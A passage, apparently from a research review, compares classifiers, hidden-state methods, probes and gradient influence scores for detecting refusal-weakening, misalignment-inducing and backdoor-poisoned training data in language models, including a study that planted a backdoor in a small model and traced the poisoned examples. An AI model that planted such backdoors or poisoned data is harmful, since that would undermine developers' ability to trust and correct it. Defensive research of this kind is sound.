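A good classifier is the natural first choice for openly harmful text. WildGuard and Llama Guard find most of it before training and rarely mistake refusals for harm. Gradients might help rank the examples that the classifier flags, but the retraining results in DATE-LM are too noisy to show whether they do.

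For finding safety-degrading examples, current evidence favors hidden states over gradients. LARF, which uses hidden states, beat a gradient score when both removed the same amount of data, and it used far less compute. Nobody has compared LARF with a judge instructed to look for text that weakens refusals, or with SimpleLoRIF, the gradient method with the best results on this kind of data.

The best signals for detecting narrow bad data differ before and after training. Before training, a classifier can recognise bad advice, but the original models' gradients barely distinguished insecure code from secure code in the test by Reddy and colleagues. After training, influence scores can show which examples contributed most to the misalignment. If the developer can describe the unwanted trait as a direction in the model, a probe may do this almost as well, especially when the training data resembles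 the situations in which the trait appears.

Gradients are well suited to finding a few wrong facts in otherwise ordinary data, at least in small models, because the text looks normal and a general probe for harm has nothing to detect. However, the developer needs to see the model give a wrong answer before tracing it back to the training data.

For backdoors, no study compares a classifier, a probe and a gradient score at the same budget with retraining. Kowal and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They planted a backdoor in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, looked for internal features that appeared only after the poisoned training, and used Concept Influence to find the examples behind those features. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, but half of the examples were poisoned, so a random ranking would score 0.5. The method also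 requires a model that has already learned the backdoor.
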